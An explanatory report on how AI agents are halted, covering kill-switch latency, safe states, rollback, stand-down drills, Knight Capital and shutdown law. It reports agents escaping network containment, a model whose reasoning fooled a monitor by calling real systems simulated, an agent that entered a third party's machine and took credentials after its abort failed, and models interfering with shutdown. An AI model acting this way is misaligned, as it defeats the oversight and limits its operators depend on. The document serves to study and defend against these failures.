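The broadest way to stop an agent is at the service that runs its model. OpenAI announced a system of this kind, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a person or a monitor ends a job, the model can take up to 35 seconds to stop producing output for it, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, which is safer than letting them all through but would halt a lot of harmless work.

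CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running without the model. If the model had already written and started a program that sends refunds, cutting off the model would not stop the refunds. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, and the company has separate ways to withdraw models from customers. Developers cannot use this kind of stop on an openly available model that someone else runs.

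### How long a stop takes

The number of actions an agent takes before it halts is

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the number of actions per second, t₁ is the time needed to detect the problem, t₂ the time to decide to stop, and t₃ the time for the stop to take effect. The table uses invented figures for an agent that takes two actions a second.

| | Detect | Decide | Revoke | Actions before the halt |
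|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 10 seconds | 320 |
| The person decides twice as fast | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 200 |
| Revocation is twice as fast | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 5 seconds | 310 |
| Automatic cut-off | 3 seconds in total | | | 6 |

In this example, a faster switch barely helps, because most of the delay comes from making the decision. An automatic cut-off avoids that delay but will sometimes halt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. A false alarm does little harm if staff can easily resume the work, so automatic cut-offs are best suited to work that is safe to interrupt.

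On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The 35 seconds that Control Room needs is negligible compared with that delay.

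At two actions a second, an agent could take about 20,000 actions in that time. The actual harm seems to have been slight. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with its task.

Detection can fail because a monitor relies on the agent's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning described the real systems as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half. People can also see a warning and make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the ExploitGym test continue in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

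The formula is less useful when a single action does all the damage. In the PocketOS case, one request deleted the data in nine seconds, so a person who needed 160 seconds to stop the agent would have been two and a half minutes too late. Even a three-second cut-off might have stopped only the agent, because Railway already had the request and would have kept deleting unless it could cancel the job. Protection against such actions has to come from a check beforehand or a way to undo them, such as the deletion delay that Railway later added.

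A credential's lifetime limits the damage an agent can do when nobody notices a problem. At two actions a second, an agent can take at most 7,200 actions before a one-hour credential expires, or 1,200 before a ten-minute one does. This limit disappears if the harness renews the credential without checking whether the task should continue.

A token's lifetime can also determine how quickly revocation takes effect. Many systems accept a signed token without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A company may revoke such a token and see a confirmation on screen, while the agent keeps using it until it expires. With a one-hour token, t₃ could be almost an hour instead of ten seconds. A company that relies on revocation therefore needs either very short token lifetimes or systems that check with the issuer on each request.

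### Safe state

A system is in a safe state if it can be left halted without causing further harm. An abrupt halt can leave it in an unsafe state. Suppose the electricity company owes 1,000 customers $80 each and halts its agent partway through the refunds. The bank has accepted 600 payments, but the company's records show only 550 because the agent updates them in batches. If staff restart the job from those records, 50 people will be paid twice, at a cost of $4,000, but if nobody restarts it, 400 people won't get their refunds.

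The company can prevent duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique reference and having the bank reject any reference it has already paid. It can also let the agent finish and record the current payment, then accept no more. This works for an agent caught in a harmless loop, but not for one that is paying a fraudster, so the company also needs a way to stop the agent immediately. Staff need to know when to use each kind of stop.

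When an agent that controls equipment is shut down, something else may need to run in its place to keep the equipment safe. If an agent manages a building's heating, an ordinary thermostat should take over when it stops. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes industrial designs that hand control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator once the AI has used up its allowed attempts. In an office, the fallback may be staff who still know how to do the job by hand.

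Stopping one agent can also interrupt work that depends on it. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares a complete shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine is faulty. He has a commercial interest in the comparison because his company sells a product for stopping single agents, but it is a good argument for mapping, before an emergency, which people and systems rely on each agent. Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends such a map in IT Brew's article on decommissioning. He also suggests deactivating an agent without deleting its settings, so that staff can restore it.

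The EU's AI Act requires companies to be able to stop high-risk systems safely, but this requirement, like the logging duties for those systems, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. JetStream's announcement, in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, says it already applies.

Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. After the July intrusion, OpenAI considered each research workload separately before letting it resume, and some needed further changes first. Those changes did not prevent an incident in September, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports led to the company's second pause in less than three months. OpenAI does not plan to resume training the model involved and will start a new run instead.

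### Rollback and compensating actions

After an agent is halted, someone has to deal with what it already did. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, usually from a backup or a record of changes. It is simplest when nothing else has changed since. If an agent corrupts 300 customer records at ten o'clock and staff make 2,000 valid changes by noon, restoring a backup from just before ten repairs the 300 records but erases the 2,000 changes. A log of each record's old value lets staff reverse only the agent's changes, though they still need to check any record that both they and the agent edited.

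Rollback cannot undo effects outside the company's own systems. Restoring its payment database would not recover a refund already sent to a customer, and it might erase the company's evidence that it had paid. The company would need a compensating action, a new action meant to offset an earlier one, such as asking the customer to return the money or sending a letter that corrects a misleading one.

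In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a systematic way to undo a partly finished long transaction. They divided the transaction into steps and gave each step a compensating action. If the transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, when a customer moves house, an agent might close her old account, open a new one and transfer a $120 credit. If the company halts the agent before the transfer, the credit is stuck in the closed account. The system would then close the new account and reopen the old one, and staff could start again.

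The agent's credential may no longer work by this point, so the compensating actions have to run under a different account. This is also safer, because an agent that has just made 300 mistakes shouldn't be trusted to repair them. Some harm has no adequate compensating action. For example, a company can ask someone to delete a confidential file, but that person may already have read it.

Staff also have to know what the agent changed. IT Brew's article on rogue agents cites a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much it had affected. The IT leaders were estimating their own ability, so the share who could do this may be lower.

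### How stops fail

A fault in the harness can prevent an agent from stopping itself. During a security test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task became impossible. The agent recognised this and used a command to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run.

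Instead of waiting, the agent looked for other ways to reach the target. It got into a third party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the agent used up its text allowance. Anthropic considers this less worrying than its other incidents because the agent had tried to stop. However, the agent still entered a third party's machine, and its reasoning did not address whether it had permission.

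In terms of Bouke's model, the agent was willing to stop, but g, the chance that it actually stopped safely, was zero. A log that recorded only how the run ended would not have shown whether the agent was unwilling to stop or unable to do so safely. Only 26 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit treated a safe stop as a full, separate outcome, so most published tests provide little evidence about whether agents stop when they should.

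An agent that stops can start again if the harness leaves it running. Bouke cites a benchmark in which models correctly refused to continue a search and then, after more searching, reversed between 20% and 67% of those refusals. The harness should therefore treat an agent's request to stop as final until a person has looked at it.

In 2025 tests, some models interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down. Later work found that clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour but did not always eliminate it. The failures of January and September 2026 had a simpler cause, which was that neither stop worked when triggered. A company should be able to find such a fault by testing the stop in advance.

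### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations give an agent no access to their systems until it has passed a stand-down drill. In the drill, someone orders the agent to stop, and the organisation checks that the agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped acting. The proposal is aimed particularly at national security and critical infrastructure, but the refund agent could be put through the same drill.

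Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a practical shutdown test for internet providers. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a queued message to a supplier, then withdraws permission halfway through. Testers don't accept a green light on a dashboard as proof that the agent stopped. They check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the tasks passed to other agents ended, and the logs recorded it all.

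Agents that work as a team need to go through the shutdown drill together. If one agent stops, another may find its unfinished task in a shared queue and continue it. An agent may also have started helpers that do not appear on the operator's screen. The agents in the Hugging Face test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so testing each one alone would have missed much of what they could do. Drills should include agents that have already shared work, and operators should send the stop order while the agents are still sharing it.

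A reasonable pass would require all of the following:

- **No further actions:** the logs of the systems the agents use show nothing new from any agent in the team after the deadline.
- **No remaining access:** every credential fails when a tester tries to use it.
- **No delayed effects:** queued jobs stay cancelled or on hold, and no software restarts the agents.
- **A safe state:** staff can say which actions finished, which did not, and how to continue the work without the agents.

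The company should set the deadline for shutting down an agent according to the harm it can tolerate. If it can tolerate 20 wrong refunds and the agent makes two a second, detecting the problem, deciding to stop the agent and revoking its access must take no more than ten seconds in total, which is too little time to wait for a person to decide. The company could also slow the agent to one refund every five seconds, which would allow 100 seconds for the same number of mistakes.

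Some drills should happen at inconvenient times and with something broken. SANS, which provides security training, suggests asking whether anyone would get an alert within the hour on a Saturday, how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so. Telukunta and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults to check that safeguards work. For example, a tester could disable the main stop and see whether staff use a second one or spend time trying to repair the first.

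Passing one drill is weak evidence that the next stop will work. If a company runs 20 drills without a failure, the chance that the next stop fails could still plausibly be as high as 14%, by the calculation auditors use for samples. Bringing that below 5% would take about 60 clean drills, and a change to the harness could make the earlier ones irrelevant. Simulated changes are safer than real ones but may use different connections. Both versions of the drill are proposals in opinion articles, so it is not yet known how often real companies would pass.

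### Trading kill switches and Knight Capital

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years, because trading software can lose a lot of money before anyone understands what is wrong. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm must be able to shut down its systems without creating disorderly trading.

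US rules put more weight on checks before an order reaches the market. The Market Access Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above set limits. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital.

On 1 August 2012, Knight introduced new trading software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. Customers' orders activated an old, unused function on that server. The function did not track whether those orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

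Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed those messages as alerts. Staff later tried to fix the problem while trading continued. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

If the loss had built up evenly, it would have come to about $170,000 a second, and a halt after 160 seconds would have limited it to roughly $27 million, about 6% of the actual loss. Cancelling orders would not have been enough, because Knight already owned billions of dollars of shares it did not want and had sold billions more that it did not have. It also had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back the ones it had sold, an expensive compensating action.

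Trading firms have an easier task than most companies with agents. Orders follow standard formats, each exchange can identify the firm that sent them, and a firm can usually cancel an order until someone accepts it. An office agent may act through email, a database and a supplier's website in the same minute, and no single command cancels its actions in all three. Knight's other weakness is easier for any company to correct. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff when a serious problem developed, so they kept looking for the fault while the system went on trading.

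## Who may order a shutdown

Governments have few rules on when to stop a system and who decides, just as Knight Capital had few. No US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, so when the government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop needs a technical means of interrupting the system, someone with the authority to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and a rule on whose knowledge counts. Suppose the electricity company's refund agent starts paying the wrong people. The IT department can revoke its credential, but only the head of customer service may have the authority to interrupt refunds. The two need to have agreed whether five wrong payments are enough to justify a stop or it takes fifty. If a customer rings to report a strange payment, whoever answers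 needs a way to get that report to someone who can act on it.

People can fail to stop a system even when they have the means and the authority to do so. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, people walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, and the man died ten days later.

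### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. Excluding 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

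In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. This partly reflects a strict definition, because a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count. When a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez counts that as no stop. The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
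|---|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, usually the legal authority to require one. The pattern was very different for agentic systems, which Perez defines to include robots and self-driving vehicles.

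| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 86% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 20% |

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because victims mainly lack a law that makes someone remove it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. That assumption is extreme, since many of these cases might have counted as legal gaps anyway. Perez's narrower check lowers the share only to 68%.

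The result for agentic systems is weak evidence about office agents, because only six of the 30 cases with missing technology involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. For a vehicle, the missing technology may be a way to detect a hazard in time, as in the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, but a company can usually revoke an office agent's credential with ordinary software. The data also stop in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

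The two models' answers matched on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the differences using fixed rules and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 cases where the answers matched, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. The database contains only reported harms, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. The database therefore can't show how often attempts to stop AI systems fail.

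### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations doing defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5.21pm Washington time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals everywhere from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could shut off the models but had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including users the order did not cover. Willison (2026) links to the announcement and includes one user's log, which shows access ending at 9.59pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

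Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards. It argues that recalling models for such weaknesses would halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

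Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic was judging evidence against its own product, and the government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two positions.

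Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of the episode. He argues that the US government has enormous power over the most capable models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

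### What the withdrawal meant for users

Customers went 19 days without Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message in the log Willison published pointed to one of them, Opus 4.8. Many customers could probably switch, but they had no time to test the replacement. A company that had tested its agent only with Fable 5 had to either run an untested combination of model and harness or do the work by hand.

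Security teams had a harder problem, because for at least two weeks they lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities. The order was meant to keep that ability from attackers. There appear to be no public figures on how much work the withdrawal interrupted.

McCann warned companies not to expect a simple return to normal. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so an agent may change models partway through a task. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for those services to restore it.

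Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could let domestic users keep access under a similar order, but companies would have to collect more personal data from everyone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, by contrast, worries that a supplier able to alter or withdraw a model is a risk to the buyer. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

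On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

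On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument is based on what Anthropic could do, so it would apply to almost any supplier that hosts or updates its own models. The Fable 5 withdrawal shows how suddenly a customer can lose a model, although the government caused that withdrawal. The government's argument is also awkward for supporters of kill-switch laws, because those laws would require developers to keep much the same ability that the Pentagon objects to.

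Contracts and system design could reduce the conflict. The military could run a fixed version of a model on its own computers and accept updates only when it chose to. The supplier then could not withdraw the model during an operation, but it also could not stop a model that began to behave dangerously. The military would therefore need its own staff who could recognise the problem and halt the model.

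### What the EU and US texts would require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar control. Under Article 26, deployers must suspend their use of such a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

Perez points out that no public authority can order anyone to press the stop button. National authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. The act does not define a safe state or specify who may restart a system.

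The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would give the government more direct power over shutdowns. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Act covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn the company operating them at least $500 million a year. These companies would have to be able to block accounts, disable individual capabilities, reduce a model's computing power or shut it down.

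The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Perez adds that the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

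Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to order a shutdown with companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, which needed every senator's consent, but Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

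The Stop Rogue AI Act mainly covers agents inside an organisation's own network. According to the announcement from Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards agency NIST would publish guidance on finding agents, identifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The announcement does not mention any government power to order a shutdown.

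| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop what | The deployer's overseers: a high-risk system | The largest developers: their own models | Sellers of advanced models: those models | Federal agencies and contractors: agents they use |
| Who may order it | The overseer, or the deployer under Article 26 | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | The organisation using the agent |
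| Evidence needed | For the deployer's duty, reason to think there is a risk | A covered incident | The company's judgement | The organisation's judgement, guided by NIST |
| Review | None specific to the button | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | No government order to review | No government order to review |
| Status in December 2026 | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 at the earliest | Sent to a House subcommittee; not passed | Fast-track blocked; not passed | Introduced 9 September; not passed |

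None of the three US bills appears to have become law by early December. The day before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

The UK has no comparable law, and its government rejected an amendment on shutdown powers. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to running systems. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because any agency head can make the request, it is unclear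 who would act first.

### The case for a shutdown law

Ted Lieu's office argues in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that nothing now requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. Two recent failures support the case for a minimum standard. The abort command in one of Anthropic's security tests did not work, and neither did OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September. But both companies had a stop mechanism and believed it worked, so requiring one would have changed little unless the rule also required regular tests.

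The other argument is that clear authority would make government orders more predictable, because a company would know in advance what could trigger an order and how to challenge it. Ryoji Morii, founder of the Japanese firm Insynergy, says in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* that a legal kill switch also needs someone who must decide in real time, and a record of why they made that decision.

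It is doubtful that the bill addresses the problems behind the Fable 5 withdrawal, as Lieu's office says it does. The government's concern was that people could get round the model's safeguards. Nobody had reported that the model was out of control or had killed anyone, so none of the triggers Anadolu lists clearly fits. The Commerce Department might therefore have used export controls even if the bill had been law. If Congress wants to replace that improvised use of export controls, it has to cover dangerous misuse as well as loss of control, and specify how the new power relates to export controls.

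### Late action and copies elsewhere

A government order will often arrive too late. OpenAI noticed signs of the Hugging Face intrusion about six days after the agents had entered the company's systems. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and was far too small to count as a covered incident. An emergency power is more useful against harm that continues or recurs, such as a faulty update that makes agents at hundreds of companies delete records over several days.

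The AI Kill Switch Act would also miss some models. It covers companies that offer a system to outside users, so it might not have applied to the experimental model that entered the Medicare statistics portal. An order to a developer would not stop copies of an openly available model on other people's computers, or programs that an agent had already started.

Paul's worry about prescription software applies less to Lieu's bill than to Kennedy's, because Lieu's financial thresholds exclude most companies. But a hospital's software may run on a large developer's model, so a shutdown order to the developer could still disable the hospital's software.

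### How much evidence should justify a halt

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises concerns about how a shutdown would affect businesses that depend on a model. The more a shutdown would cost them, the stronger the evidence an official should need before ordering it. Suppose a full halt costs users $2 million a day, and a suspected fault, if real, would cause $100 million of harm that the halt would prevent. By the reasoning of Learned Hand's test for precautions, the halt is worth ordering if the probability that the fault is real exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the harm it would prevent, which is 2% for a one-day halt.

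| Order | Cost of the halt | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one capability for a day | $0.2 million | 0.2% |
| Shut down the whole model for a day | $2 million | 2% |
| Shut down the whole model for 19 days | $38 million | 38% |

Given these invented figures, an official could reasonably order a one-day halt on weak evidence but should need much better evidence for a halt as long as Fable 5's. This supports the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. It also shows a gap in the bill, which Perez notes sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

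The harm a halt can do also gives attackers a reason to target the shutdown switch. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is an extreme version of this worry. A more ordinary danger is that someone impersonates an official and shuts down a model that banks and hospitals depend on. Perez wants companies to verify who sent a stop command and whether that person has the authority to give it. Checking takes time, so companies and officials would need to set up the channel for stop commands beforehand.

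### Perez's proposed remedies

Perez proposes an emergency power over the companies that supply the infrastructure agents run on, including computing providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests. An agency could use it to prevent serious, imminent harm, even if no incident had yet occurred. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and state the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need, and those affected could get a prompt review.

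A power to order cloud providers to shut down machines would reach some agents that a developer cannot stop, including those running openly available models on rented computers. These agents would be hard to find because cloud providers seldom know what their machines are doing, and shutting down the wrong machines could interrupt unrelated businesses. The power would work much better if each agent had an identity that the provider could trace to a deployer. It would still not reach machines in a country that refused to cooperate.

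Perez therefore wants every company that would have to help stop an agent to agree on a plan before the agent starts work. Voluntary cooperation can work without such a plan, as it did when security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm from 2008. But one participant said the group could not force members to do anything, because they would quit. A binding plan makes sense for an agent that runs a power grid but would be excessive for one that sorts a small firm's email.

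Another suggestion is to build processors that stop unless someone regularly renews their permission to run. Such a chip could halt an agent even if nobody noticed a problem, provided whoever renews the permission checks the agent first. But if the renewal service failed, many harmless systems would stop too. Perez also notes that much depends on who decides whether to renew the permission and what evidence they use.

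Perez would give more weight to what deployers know. A hospital may see a model's mistakes before the developer does, but under the EU's act it must report a serious incident to the provider before the authorities. He would have it report to both at once. If a deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Owners of outside systems should have the same right, including Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible.

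Perez's remaining proposals are safeguards for when a stop fails. Equipment controlled by an agent would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Some irreversible actions, such as deletions and large transfers, would take effect only after a delay, and copies of essential records would be kept where the agent cannot reach them. The PocketOS case supports the delay and the copies. There is no comparable evidence for the infrastructure power, because no country has tried it.

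Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to provide a minimum service while their AI systems were off. This would make officials less reluctant to order a halt, but the organisations would have to keep enough trained staff to work without them. Regulators would have to decide how long the minimum service must last. A hospital that planned for a one-day outage would not have been ready for the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable.
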